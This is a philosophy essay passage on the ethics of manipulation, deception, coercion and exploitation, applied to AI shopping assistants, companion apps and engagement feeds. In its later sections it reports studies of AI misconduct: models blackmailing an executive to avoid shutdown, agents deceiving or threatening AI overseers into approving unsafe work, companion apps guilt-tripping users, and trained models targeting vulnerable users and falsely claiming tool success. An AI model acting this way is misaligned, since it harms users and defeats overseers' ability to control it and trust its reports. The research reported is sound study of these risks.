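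The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests judging whether such a right is ad hoc by asking whether we have independent reason to think it exists. We do for a right not to be misled. If a man tells a stranger on a train that he "studied in Cambridge", meaning a two-week summer course, she has a small complaint even if he isn't trying to get her to do anything. That right explains her complaint, so we have a reason to accept it that doesn't come from the debate about manipulation.

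Parmer's other doubt is harder to answer. The lawyer in Gibert's example, like Molly, hopes that people will draw a poorly supported conclusion, because the witness's charm is no evidence of his expertise. If Tom has a right against Molly's remark, the jurors might seem to have a right against the lawyer's choice of witness. Gibert could reply that Molly abuses Tom's trust. People usually mention a fact because it is relevant, and Tom takes her remark as friendly information, whereas jurors know that each side picks its own witnesses. This distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't help with the sulking friend, who misleads nobody.

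Renzo, who also criticises Gibert's view in a 2025 article, thinks manipulation is wrong in itself because it turns people's own judgement against them. This seems to describe what Molly does. Tom sensibly doesn't pursue women who aren't interested in him, and Molly uses his good sense to remove her rival. If she had misled him about Sue's taste only as a joke, he would have held the same false belief but had less reason to feel used. A right not to be misled doesn't explain this difference, though Gibert could say that the joke simply harms Tom less. The basketball player is a problem for Renzo's account, because she also turns her opponent's judgement against him. Anyone who accepts the account must either condemn her or excuse her roughly as Parmer does.

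### Which rights AI influence might infringe

The shopping assistant infringes the customer's right not to be misled. The AI agent's threat falls outside the Reductive View because a threat gives its victim an additional reason to comply. One could extend the view by appealing to the person's right to keep the messages private, but this extension, like Berman's account of threats, has trouble accounting for a bluff. A critic would then have to propose another right, such as a right against threats.

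The companion app misleads a user who believes that it will be lonely. If the user knows that it cannot be lonely but stays because leaving feels awkward, the app resembles the sulking friend, and the right it infringes is hard to name. Patricia Greenspan's view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, might supply one. She suggests that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved. A company that sells an app as a supportive friend might then owe it to users to let them leave easily, but relationships of this kind have few settled terms.

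The health chatbot infringes no right by accurately describing the effects of smoking. It might infringe one if it continued after the smoker told it to stop. The rights view handles this variation better than the reasoning view does, because sound arguments need not make anyone reason worse, even when they are unwelcome.

The night-time feed is the hardest of the five. It used a record of the user's habits to work out when they were lonely, which might infringe a right over personal information. In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar consider privacy, exploitation and manipulation as objections to using AI and people's data to shape their behaviour. They argue that each objection is stronger as a criticism of the wider social structure than of dealings between individual parties. The privacy objection would not apply if the feed used no personal data and showed everyone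 its most gripping posts after midnight, but lonely users might lose just as much sleep and would still seem to have something to complain about.

### A right against mental interference

Most people accept that we have a right against interference with our bodies. The philosopher Thomas Douglas argues in *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* (2024) that we have a similar right against interference with our minds. Suppose your housemate Lucien is gloomy and refuses to see a counsellor. While he sleeps, you attach electrodes to his head and pass a small current through his brain, which lifts his mood for a week. You seem to wrong him, even though he feels better.

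Douglas then changes the story to remove one explanation at a time. If a brain tumour had already put Lucien's mood beyond his control, you did not reduce his control over it. If a barista had been drugging his coffee, his gloom was already someone else's doing, so you did not make his mood more dependent on other people. Finally, suppose the drug makes him gloomy only in dreams he never remembers, and the current makes those dreams a little less gloomy. You do not interfere with his reasoning, because he is not reasoning. Douglas thinks you still wrong him, at least mildly.

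Part of this wrong is interference with his body. But Douglas thinks the wrong would have been less serious, or of a different kind, if the current had changed Lucien's brain to a similar degree without affecting his mind. A right against mental interference would explain the difference. Some people will feel that the electrodes account for the whole wrong, and the effect on Lucien's dreams is so slight that it is hard to be sure they are mistaken.

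Douglas has an answer to the charge that the right is ad hoc, since the argument for it starts from electrodes, not from apps. *Protecting Minds* (Douglas 2026) adds an argument from self-ownership, which says that people own themselves, so they own their minds and have a right against interference with them. This right is different from a right against manipulation. A neuroscientist who secretly gave someone a true and reasonable belief by stimulating their brain would interfere with their mind, but on Noggle's account might not manipulate them.

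### Whether the night-time feed infringes it

The feed works through what the user sees and feels, not through electrodes. In the 2024 paper, Douglas comes closer to this kind of influence when he imagines you cheering up Lucien's dreams with a buzzing sound that Lucien associates with good news. *Protecting Minds* extends the right to some influences that change people's mental states through processes insensitive to the reasons that bear on the change. In *New Book*, a blog post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute, Douglas gives the example of loot boxes, which are packages of random prizes in computer games. He says that designers who use them to boost players' desire to keep playing likely infringe the right.

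The verdict on the feed depends on how it keeps people scrolling. If an occasional good post trains the user to keep looking for the next one, the feed resembles a loot box, and the desire to scroll grows whether or not the user has a reason to scroll. The objection is weaker if the feed merely shows interesting posts to someone who is awake, because interest in a post is partly a response to what it contains.

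Lucien's story also helps answer two defences that the feed's operator might offer. The first is that the user was already unable to stop, but Lucien was already unable to control his mood when he had the tumour, and you still seemed to wrong him. The second is that the user could have deleted the app. Douglas imagines that Lucien knew about your plan and could have locked his bedroom door but never got around to it, and thinks you would wrong him just as much. Consent is a better defence, because people can waive the right, but someone who agrees to personalised recommendations has not obviously agreed to let a company strengthen a compulsion.

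The right is difficult to define in a way that covers the feed without covering much of ordinary life. Douglas gives the example of wearing perfume on a date, which may cause attraction without engaging the other person's reason. The description of Douglas's research project in CORDIS, the European Union's research database, names a similar worry about standard marketing techniques as the most important objection to the right. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* likewise warns that, without a threshold, the right would apply to news that makes people anxious and friends who disappoint them.

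Douglas excludes trivial interference, which might include the feed's effect. In *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"* (2026), a short post about the book, he suggests that the seriousness of an interference may depend on the importance of the mental state it changes. A state can be important because many others depend on it, or because the person identifies with it. An urge to see one more post is unlikely to be important in either way. Months of late nights might change things that matter more, such as how much someone cares about their friends, but Douglas is unsure whether such knock-on effects count.

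Some of Douglas's earlier work is also more cautious. *Two Ways to Frustrate a Desire* (Birks and Douglas 2017) compares pouring away a man's tea with spraying a chemical that removes his desire to drink it. The spray seems worse in one respect, because it changes what he wants. But Birks and Douglas conclude that a principle based on this difference needs so many qualifications that it cannot explain what is wrong with many ordinary nudges or subliminal advertisements. They also set aside cases in which someone strengthens a competing desire. The feed may work this way, strengthening the user's wish to scroll without changing the wish to sleep.

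### A common feature or a label

Douglas defines a right against some treatment as a pro tanto duty, owed to the person, not to treat them in that way. On this definition, saying that the feed wrongs its users because it infringes their rights means that it wrongs them because it breaches a duty owed to them. Every act that wrongs someone, including theft and assault, breaches such a duty, so "it infringes a right" is only a formal label for what the cases share. We also can't use it to decide a disputed case. Locke's captain had a right to a fairer price if and only if the merchant wronged him, and we can't settle whether he did by appealing to the idea of a right.

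The particular rights are much more informative. A reviewer applying a right not to be misled would look at what the shopping assistant says about stock, while one applying a right against mental interference would look at how the feed changes what its users want. These rights explain different wrongs. Self-ownership might connect some of them, as it connects the body and the mind in Douglas's second argument, but owning oneself does not obviously include a claim to accurate information about a shop's stock.

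The right against mental interference best covers the feed, but it also brings back part of the reasoning view. Douglas identifies mental interference partly by asking whether a process is sensitive to reasons, much as Gorin identifies manipulation. Gibert could not simply adopt this right, because the saleswoman's trick with the suits probably also works by a process that is insensitive to reasons. To maintain that the saleswoman does nothing wrong, Gibert would have to say that the effect is trivial or that the customer has waived his right, and she has already objected to explanations of the second kind. If she accepted them here, she and Parmer could agree that the feed wrongs its user and that the saleswoman does not wrong her customer. They would disagree mainly about whether the user should call that wrong "manipulation".

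## The view that these are separate wrongs

On the separate-wrongs view, deception, manipulation, coercion and exploitation are wrong for different reasons, although all four are ways of getting something out of other people. The view also holds that the shopping assistant's customer and the feed's user have complaints with different explanations. If quite different rights protect the two people, there may be no reason to expect a shared explanation.

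### Four complaints and four remedies

Each kind of influence works on something different. Deception works on beliefs, and coercion works on options. A guilt trip works on the will by making it harder for the companion app's user to do what they think best. Exploitation works on the terms of a relationship. Locke's merchant leaves the captain's beliefs and will alone and gives him an option he lacked, but charges him an unfair price.

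| Kind of influence | What it works on | The victim's complaint | What would put it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception (the false stock warning) | Beliefs | "I decided on the basis of something false." | The truth, and a chance to reverse the decision |
| Manipulation by pressure (the guilt-inducing goodbye) | The will | "You made it hard to do what I thought best." | An end to the pressure, and an easy way to leave |
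| Coercion (the threat to publish messages) | Options | "You took away a choice I was entitled to." | Withdrawal of the threat, and release from the deal |
| Exploitation (the 5,000-pound anchor) | Terms | "You took unfair advantage of my position." | Fairer terms, or return of the excess |

The best evidence for separate wrongs is that these remedies are not interchangeable. A discount would not resolve the customer's complaint, because the shop would still have lied to her. The captain already knows the truth and needs a lower price. The night-time feed fits the last row less well. A share of the advertising revenue would give its users fairer terms, but it would not satisfy someone who had wanted to sleep.

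Victims also experience these wrongs differently. Mahon (2024), in *Why deception is worse than coercion*, quotes the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's comparison of threats and fraud. Victims of an open threat often feel afraid and powerless, but they know what kind of transaction they are in. Victims of fraud cannot respond while it is happening, and may feel humiliated when they discover the trick.

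The law classifies these wrongs somewhat differently. Mahon discusses an 1887 Massachusetts case in which a wife signed a promissory note because her husband threatened her. The judge, Oliver Wendell Holmes, wrote that there would have been no contract at all if someone had forced her hand to write her name, but he grouped agreements made under threat with those made by fraud. It makes sense to let the victims of either cancel. But two acts can call for the same remedy without being the same wrong. A shop should refund a customer it cheated, and it should also refund one it overcharged by accident.

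### Mahon's argument about deception and coercion

Mahon argues against two common assumptions, that coercion is worse than deception when both do the same harm and that deception is permissible whenever coercion is. He counts psychological harm, so he is comparing, for example, a robbery and a fraud that leave their victims equally poor and equally upset.

Mahon's argument against the first assumption depends on what victims know. A bank teller who hands over money at gunpoint knows that she is carrying out the robber's will, and may find a chance to resist or escape. Someone who gives a con artist money for a church roof doesn't know there is anything to resist. Physical force can also leave people helpless, but a man whom kidnappers drag from his bed knows they are not his friends, whereas a spy who mistakes enemy agents for his own team will hand them his bags. Mahon concludes that deception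 is the most complete way of treating someone merely as a means. Korsgaard, who traces lies and force to the same wrong, also suggests in a footnote that lies may be the deeper violation.

The argument shows that deceived people are often less able to defend themselves, but not that deception is always worse when the harm is equal. How much it helps to know about a wrong depends on what the person can do about it. Someone tied to a chair knows what is happening and can do nothing, while the shopping assistant's customer could look up the coat on another website.

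Mahon uses an example from Joseph Betz to argue against the second assumption. The police have surrounded a house where a murderer is hiding. They may storm it if he refuses to surrender, and may even kill him if he fights back. Betz thinks they still may not trick him into surrendering by saying nobody will prosecute him.

Mahon argues on Kantian grounds that deception is always wrong, while coercion is only sometimes wrong. Everyone, including a murderer, can agree that the police may use force against people who threaten innocent lives when nothing else will stop them. So the police can use force on the murderer without treating him merely as a means. But nobody can agree to a particular deception and still be deceived by it. Mahon adds that people cannot agree to deception in general either, because agreeing to it would destroy the trust that deception relies on.

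This explanation compares a general rule about force with a particular lie. If we compare a rule about force with a rule about lying, the difference is much less clear. Poker players agree to a game that allows bluffing and still fall for bluffs. People could similarly agree that the police may lie to armed fugitives, and a frightened fugitive might still believe the lie. Betz's verdict is also open to doubt, because many people would think it better to lie to the murderer than to shoot him. Some hostage negotiators agree with Betz, but their reason is that negotiations go better when hostage takers can trust the police. That reason concerns the effects of lying, and it would not apply to a lie that nobody discovered.

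### What different permissions would show

Suppose that lies and force were wrong because of the same feature, and that one of them always had more of it. Any reason that justifies the worse act would then also justify the milder one. If force is worse, police who may shoot the murderer may also lie to him, a conclusion Betz rejects. If lies are worse, a man who may lie to his sister-in-law to protect her surprise party may also lock her in a room, a conclusion almost everyone rejects. If both rejections are right, we can't rank the two acts on a single scale, and they look like different wrongs with different excuses.

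A defender of a single feature might reply that the lie about the party has much less of that feature than the locked room does. This reply explains the party case but not the siege, because a man killed by the police loses control over everything.

A better reply is that the same circumstances can remove the feature from one act and leave it in the other. Mahon's own argument has this form. He thinks deception and wrongful coercion both treat people merely as means, but force against a dangerous person does not. So different permissions are compatible with a single wrong-making feature, as long as its defender can explain why the feature is absent in one case and present in the other. People who bluff at poker would not accept Mahon's explanation, but there may be a better one.

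Wilson's *Norms of Truthfulness and Non-Deception in Kantian Ethics* also relies on a single Kantian concern, for "inner freedom", but reaches a different result. Inner freedom is the capacity to govern oneself by reason instead of desire. Respecting it requires us to let other people run their own lives and make their own mistakes. Someone who lies to a rival about the way to a job interview fails to respect it, and so does someone who gives careless directions to save time.

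But Wilson thinks inner freedom sometimes permits a lie. Mary has left an abusive partner and asks a friend whether the partner would take her back. The friend knows he would, and that the abuse would probably do lasting damage to Mary's ability to direct her own life. The friend should first refuse to answer and explain why. If Mary would take the refusal as a yes, the friend may lie as a last resort, but should also help her deal with the underlying problem. On Mahon's view, this lie would be wrong.

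Mahon and Wilson agree that wrongful deception fails to respect people as rational agents, but disagree about whether deception can ever be permissible. Their shared premise does not settle that question, so each needs a further account of what respect requires, and most of the difficult cases depend on that account. This fits the looser kind of unity, in which one general wrong takes several forms.

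### Views that divide manipulation itself

Manipulation alone may be more than one wrong. On Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people manipulate others by deceiving them or "by playing upon a supposed weakness". In his best-known example, a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to be suicidal in front of a police officer. The officer believes him and takes him to the hospital. The psychiatrist doesn't believe him, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him at the officer's request.

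The man tricks the officer and outmanoeuvres the psychiatrist. If he manipulates both of them, as the *Encyclopedia* suggests, even an either-or definition may be too narrow, because the psychiatrist has no false belief and no obvious weakness. Manipulation also may not need its own row in the table, because the first half of Rudinow's definition belongs with deception and the second half is close to exploitation.

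*An Elusive Concept* (Cohen 2025) gives a counterexample to the view that manipulation is the same kind of pressure as coercion, only weaker. A gang member threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes. In another version, a rich man who enjoys toying with people offers you a million dollars for them. You might find the money much harder to resist than the threat, yet the threat is coercion and the offer, in Cohen's view, is manipulation. Most people would also say that you validly consented to the sale but not to the robbery. So the two must differ in something other than strength.

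Greenspan thinks manipulation typically combines coercion and deception without fitting squarely into either. In the story of the behaviourist professor trained by his students, the students in effect threatened to stop paying attention if he stood in the wrong place, and he didn't know they were doing it on purpose. The *Encyclopedia* objects that some manipulation involves only one of the two. Teenagers can press a friend to smoke without creating any false belief, and a misleading hint need not pressure anyone.

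Greenspan's account of the *complaint* survives this objection. She thinks wrongful manipulation sets unfair terms of social exchange, somewhat like price-fixing, because the manipulator takes more than a fair share of power over the other person's choice. This can happen even when the victim notices the manipulation. A colleague who always puts on a show of panic and asks for your approval just before your class wrongs you by trying to rush you, even if you have learned to say no. Her account also explains why we excuse some manipulation by subordinates. An employee who lets the boss take credit for an idea, because the boss would otherwise reject it, may only be making up for terms that were already unfair.

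On Greenspan's account, manipulation uses a mixture of methods but gives rise to a single complaint, which is about unfair terms. Her view therefore gives less support to the idea of separate wrongs than it first appears to. The same complaint could cover Locke's merchant, and perhaps the lie and the threat. But to apply it we would need to know what a fair share of power over someone's choice is, which may differ between a shop, a friendship and a companion app.

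Cohen denies that any definition, even an either-or one, can capture manipulation. He treats it as a cluster concept, meaning that people apply the word based on several criteria, none of them necessary. The more criteria an act meets, the closer it is to a typical case. Cohen's chapter *Manipulation* lists ten criteria, including exploiting a psychological vulnerability, acting for the influencer's own sake, hiding the influence and making someone a pawn in a larger plan.

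Cohen gives examples of deception without manipulation and of manipulation without deception. In the first, a grumpy man who doesn't want to talk tells a passer-by that he has no idea where the market is. He is lying, but he isn't trying to steer her, so Cohen thinks he does not manipulate her. In the second, someone asks to go first at a photocopier "because I have to make some copies". The statement is true but gives no real reason for going first, yet Cohen cites research in which such requests worked as well as ones that gave a real reason. He counts this as manipulation.

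Cohen also holds that manipulation is not typically bad, and that it seems bad only because people think of the most extreme examples. This conclusion depends partly on how much ordinary tact he counts as manipulation. The cluster account is more useful for its implication that two wrongful acts of manipulation might meet almost entirely different criteria, so their victims may not have the same complaint.

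### Influence between AI agents

An experiment with AI agents shows how differently these methods can work. In most of the tests that Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Inter-Agent Influence*, one agent asked another, the overseer, to approve something the overseer had grounds to reject: a plan that had to meet a data-protection policy, code with a security flaw, or a research report that had to follow a registered method. In a fourth setting, two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. In a fifth, one research agent tried to draw another into an unproductive line of work.

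The researchers told the influencing agent to persuade, deceive or coerce, and compared the outcomes with runs without such an instruction. For coercion, they gave it tools that could disrupt the overseer's work or expose a named person to financial and reputational harm. The first column of results covers the three approval settings, and the other two cover the negotiation.

| Instruction | Change in approval rate | Won its preferred meeting time | Ended without a meeting |
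|---|---|---|---|
| Deceive | +31.2 percentage points | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Persuade | +18.9 percentage points | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Coerce | +5.7 percentage points | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Without an instruction to influence, agents won their preferred time in only 2.7% of negotiations. In the research setting, which tested only persuasion, the share of agents that changed direction was 21.4 percentage points higher with the instruction than without it.

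The approval figures partly reflect the study's design, because influencers could keep trying after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the overseer's first decision. The figure for coercion is low partly because some models refused to coerce. When Smith and colleagues counted only runs in which the agent attempted coercion as instructed, the effect was about 15 points, though they think this figure is too high.

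Overseers usually recognised threats. When they rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time, and in 77% of these rejections they said it had no bearing on the decision. False claims succeeded much more often. Smith and colleagues conclude that an agent's resistance to open pressure gives little assurance that it will resist deception, which is a good reason to test resistance to each separately.

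The methods were hard to separate in practice. In the approval settings, 57% of the persuasion runs contained a false claim, although the instructions forbade inventing facts. So did 42% of the coercion runs. Of the 943 approvals that followed a threat, 99.7% came either in the overseer's first reply or after the influencer had also argued its case. No overseer gave the threat as its reason for approving. The overseers may have accepted the arguments, or used them as an excuse for giving in to the threat.

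None of this shows that deception is morally worse than coercion, just as pickpockets may succeed more often than muggers without being worse people. Nor does it show that the two wrongs differ. If an overseer approves unsafe code because another agent lied to it or threatened it, the people who use the software can complain in either case that someone defeated a safeguard meant to protect them.

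Differences in method can rule out a proposed common feature and help identify a remedy that will work. For example, a sincere threat can be wrong without involving any falsehood, so falsehood can't be the common feature. But the same method can be right in one case and wrong in another. Mahon compares a highwayman who shouts "your money or your life" with police who order a suspect to come out with his hands up. Both rely on the prospect of force, but only the highwayman acts wrongly. So the case for separate wrongs has to rest on the victims' complaints, not just on how each kind of influence works.

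### Blackmail in simulated settings

The agents in that experiment coerced because the researchers told them to. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published tests in 2025 in which models resorted to blackmail without any such instruction. In the best-known scenario, a model with access to a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless he changed his mind. These tests are the main evidence that AI systems might choose coercion for themselves, but since the executive was invented, they don't show how often such threats would occur in ordinary use or whether they would work on a real person.

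Later results suggest that willingness to coerce varies greatly between models. In the approval settings, Smith and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every coercion run and used a tool that put a named person at risk in 64–91% of them. Two Claude models made threats in fewer than 1% of their runs across all the settings with a coercion test (17 of 2,221 for Opus 4.6 and 4 of 2,240 for Sonnet 4.6). These figures measure how models respond to an instruction to coerce, so a model with a low figure might still blackmail someone without being instructed to.

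The blackmail scenario also shows why a reviewer might want more than one test. The affair was real within the story, so the model could threaten to reveal it without saying anything false, and the email would have passed a check for honesty.

### Whether the list is arbitrary

A critic may ask why there are four wrongs rather than three or nine. A list with no principle behind it might just record what people already dislike, and would not help with new cases. Anne Barnhill's advice, reported in the *Encyclopedia*, suggests a reply. She thinks that for many practical purposes we do not need to agree on what manipulation is. Instead, she says, we should find the specific feature of an influence that prompted the charge of manipulation, and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem.

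Suppose a company sells a chatbot that imitates a customer's dead mother. When the free month ends, the chatbot begs the customer not to let it go, and the company charges recently bereaved people twice the usual price. The customer is free to cancel and knows the chatbot is software, so there may be no coercion or deception. But the plea pressures a grieving person, and the price takes unfair advantage of their grief. If the company removed the plea or lowered the price, the complaint about the other would remain.

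The same procedure gives a principled way to extend the list, which is to add a new wrong when a reasonable complaint remains after the remedies for all the others have been applied. If the company removed the plea and charged everyone the same, the customer might still object that the chatbot had been designed to strengthen a longing they were trying to get over. None of the four complaints in the table quite captures this objection, though Douglas's right against mental interference might.

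With a single-feature theory, we could know in advance what any new wrong must have in common with the old ones. But to apply the agency view, we would first have to work out which decisions about the chatbot belong to the customer, and that is no easier than asking what the customer could reasonably complain about. A more serious weakness of the list is that it doesn't rank competing complaints. If the company could afford to fix only the plea or the price, the list would not determine which to fix first.

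## Exploitation of attention and vulnerability in engagement design

Unlike Locke's captain, someone who meant to sleep but scrolled for another two hours does not need better terms. It is hard to say what else they could complain about, because the feed contained no falsehoods or threats, and they chose to open it. Engagement design, the practice of building a product so that people use it longer or more often, is therefore the hardest case for anyone who thinks all wrongful influence shares one feature.

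### Unfair advantage and misused vulnerability

Alan Wertheimer measures the unfair advantage in exploitation against a fair price, which is what something would cost in a competitive market where neither side was under undue pressure or knew more than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why asking who gains more is not an adequate test. Suppose a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. If she values her life at $1 million, she gets about 99.9% of the total gain, which would suggest that she is exploiting the seller. Wertheimer's test gives the right answer, that the seller is exploiting her, because the water would cost far less if she were not desperate.

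Robert Goodin instead thinks exploitation is wrong because exploiters play for advantage when they should not, and so break a norm that requires people to protect the vulnerable. The norm applies no matter how the victim became vulnerable, so the seller should help the hiker whether bandits stole her water or she forgot to pack any.

The two accounts differ in how well they explain exploitation when no price would be fair. In an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a woman's child will die without medical treatment that she cannot afford. A millionaire offers to pay for it if she will sleep with him. He gives her an option she did not have and takes none away. Some people think he coerces her anyway, since she faces the same choice as if he had threatened to kill the child. But even if this is not coercion, he exploits her. Wertheimer's account does not easily explain why, because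 the offer would be no better if he paid her more. Goodin's does, because the child's illness gives the millionaire a reason to help, and he uses it to get sex.

Some philosophers find such verdicts puzzling. If the millionaire had no duty to pay for the treatment, he could permissibly have done nothing, and the child would have died. It seems odd that an offer the mother prefers to nothing could be morally worse than nothing. Most theorists of exploitation doubt this reasoning, and one could also conclude instead that doing nothing would have been worse than it first appeared.

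The puzzle concerns exchanges that benefit both sides, so it doesn't arise in the same way for the feed. The feed's user would turn down the extra two hours if they thought about it for a minute, while the mother might still accept the offer after a week of thought. So if the feed leaves its user worse off, it is easier to condemn than the millionaire's offer.

### What the user loses

Attention is an odd thing to take from someone because the taker does not gain what the other person loses. A thief who steals $60 has $60 to spend, but a company that keeps a user awake for two hours does not gain two hours. It gains a chance to show advertisements, which is something newspapers have always sold.

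Kathryn Lawson wrote *Simone Weil, the attention economy, and the annihilation of autonomy* as a California jury held Meta and Google liable for a young woman's childhood addiction. She draws on Weil, a French philosopher who thought that true attention is essential to ethics and truth, and argues that people who scroll surrender their thinking to machines and lose some of their capacity for human connection. This may be true of some heavy users, but one late night of scrolling is not enough to show it.

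A more modest answer is that users lose an occasion to decide. Bhargava and Velasquez point out in *Ethics of the Attention Economy* that web pages used to end. Readers then had to choose whether to load another, but many feeds now load more posts automatically. Users can still stop whenever they like, but nothing prompts them to consider it. When a waiter keeps topping up a guest's glass, the guest accepts each top-up but never decides to drink a whole bottle. Similarly, the feed's user accepts one post after another without ever deciding to spend two hours on them.

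### The argument against addictive design

Bhargava and Velasquez argue that social media companies wrong people by addicting them. They identify addiction by six signs: the activity dominates a person's thoughts, alters their mood, must increase to have the same effect, causes distress when it is unavailable, leads to conflict, and resumes after they try to stop. They blame pages that scroll endlessly, unpredictable rewards like those of a slot machine, and features that play on the desire for approval. Snapchat, for example, counts the consecutive days on which two friends have exchanged pictures, and teenagers can feel intense pressure not to break the streak.

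Their argument has three parts. The first is that addiction is harmful. Addicts lose sleep, concentration and time with their friends, and these losses damage abilities that the philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks are necessary for a life with dignity.

The second part is that companies add an insult to the harm. The more someone uses a feed, the more the company learns about what keeps that person there, so users help make the feed harder for themselves to leave. Cigarettes don't adjust to each smoker this way. Bhargava and Velasquez think that using someone's own data to addict them is more insulting than paternalism, which can imply that people don't know what is good for them, because it implies that the person's interests don't matter at all.

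The third part is that companies exploit the people they addict. Bhargava and Velasquez follow the philosopher Allen Wood in holding that exploitation is wrong when someone uses another person's vulnerability for their own ends in a way that disrespects that person. Addicts are vulnerable because they have cravings, which reminders can bring back years later. Hardly anyone can stay away from the internet the way a recovering gambler can stay away from casinos.

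The third part depends on the second, because the disrespect comes from the insult. But when a feed works without personal data, its users do not help to trap themselves, and the company still ignores whether the posts are good for them. That indifference seems to be the real insult, because few people would feel insulted if an app used the same personal data to work out when to switch itself off.

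But indifference isn't always wrong. A car salesman doesn't necessarily wrong a customer by not caring whether she needs a car. Indifference towards someone is worse when one has reason to know that they find it unusually hard to say no, which is close to Goodin's idea that vulnerability calls for protection.

### Enjoyment, the ability to stop, and good books

One objection is that people enjoy these products. Bhargava and Velasquez reply that social media could still connect friends and spread news without the addictive features. This is a good reply when a feature only prolongs use, but sometimes an addictive feature is also part of what people enjoy. Two friends may enjoy keeping up their streak, and part of the pleasure of opening a feed is not knowing what will be in it. A better reply is that someone who enjoyed the first twenty minutes can still have a complaint about the next two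 hours.

Another objection is that many users can stop. Bhargava and Velasquez accept that most people do not become addicted. They cite an estimate that 6% of the world's population is addicted to the internet, although figures vary greatly with the method. In one survey of 313 American social media users, 59% felt they were addicted. The objection also gets some support from Mikhail Valdman's view, discussed in *Exploitation and the Vulnerability Clause* (2014), that wrongful exploitation means extracting excessive benefits from someone who cannot reasonably refuse. On that view, a company does not exploit a user who could reasonably have put the phone down.

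Suppose a pub landlord knows that one of his regulars is trying to give up drinking, and texts him every Friday evening to offer a free first pint. The man can refuse, and usually does. When he gives in and stays until closing time, the landlord has still taken advantage of a weakness he knew about. Being able to stop is also a matter of degree. Jongepier and Klenk admit that one of them has installed screen-time warnings and happily clicks to ignore them. This isn't helplessness, but it suggests that a warning may be of little use to someone who wants to stop.

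The last objection is that books and games hold people's attention too. In a discussion published by American Compass, a writer says that authors try to lure readers on to the next page, much as Facebook tries to keep people using its features. Bhargava and Velasquez answer that television companies have long used ratings to choose programmes but could not adjust them continuously for each viewer. A novelist likewise cannot detect that a particular reader is lonely and change the book in response.

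This difference is real, but it can't be the whole answer, because a reader would have nothing to complain about if the novelist could rewrite the chapter and made it better. How the product holds someone's attention matters more. People often choose a thriller because they want to be unable to put it down. A player may likewise want a difficult level to absorb them for hours, but not want a daily reward that they lose if they skip a day. So the same game can keep people playing in both innocent and objectionable ways.

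### How companion apps reply to a goodbye

Real companion apps make it awkward for users to end a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular ones. They had the language model GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the authors classified them.

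In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies to goodbyes (37.4%) contained what the authors classed as emotional manipulation. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no such replies, so a companion app can evidently work without them. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Some of these replies are mild, since a friend might also say "You're leaving already?", so 37.4% is not the share of replies that wrong someone.

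The researchers then tested the tactics in an experiment with 1,161 American adults, who chatted with a specially built companion for 15 minutes and then sent it a farewell. The companion replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five messages based on those from the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes, and did not know that they would receive extra pay for staying.

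| Companion's reply to the farewell | Average time before leaving | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Says there is "one more thing" to tell | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Says it needs the user and exists only for them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

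Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger helped to explain why people sent more messages after all five tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed, and guilt did not explain any of the effects. The plea that sounds most like a guilt trip kept people for the shortest time of the five. De Freitas and colleagues suspect that people need a closer relationship before they feel guilty about leaving, so the result may not hold for someone who has used a companion for months.

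Politeness also seems to have played a part. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people replied to one of the tactics. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to go, and many did so gently. One person whose arm the companion had "grabbed" offered to come back after eight that evening.

In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and said what they thought of it. The needy plea and the grabbed arm made people more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it. "One more thing" had neither effect, although people found it more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The most effective tactic was therefore among the least likely to drive customers away, and a company that waited for complaints would probably not find it.

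### Models that learned to target susceptible users

A system can also learn to exploit vulnerable people without anyone asking it to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on approval from simulated users. After each round of conversations, training made the models more likely to give the kinds of reply that had received a thumbs-up.

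In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Some gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged them to give in, and the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to pick them out from their descriptions and encourage them, while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. In another setting, the model learned to tell users that it had booked their tickets when the booking tool had failed.

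Williams and colleagues tried to fix the problem by mixing in examples of safe behaviour, up to 75% of the training data, without much success. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the first model stopped lying about the tickets and began to talk users out of their trips. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often showed little or no change, and a test that averages over all users can easily miss harm to one in fifty.

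The users were simulated, and the researchers designed the susceptible ones to reward bad advice. The experiments therefore show how such targeting could arise, not that it has arisen in a commercial product. They also weaken the proposal that companies should optimise for satisfaction instead of time spent, because the models learned only from users' approval and still harmed the users who approved.

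### Attachment and dependence

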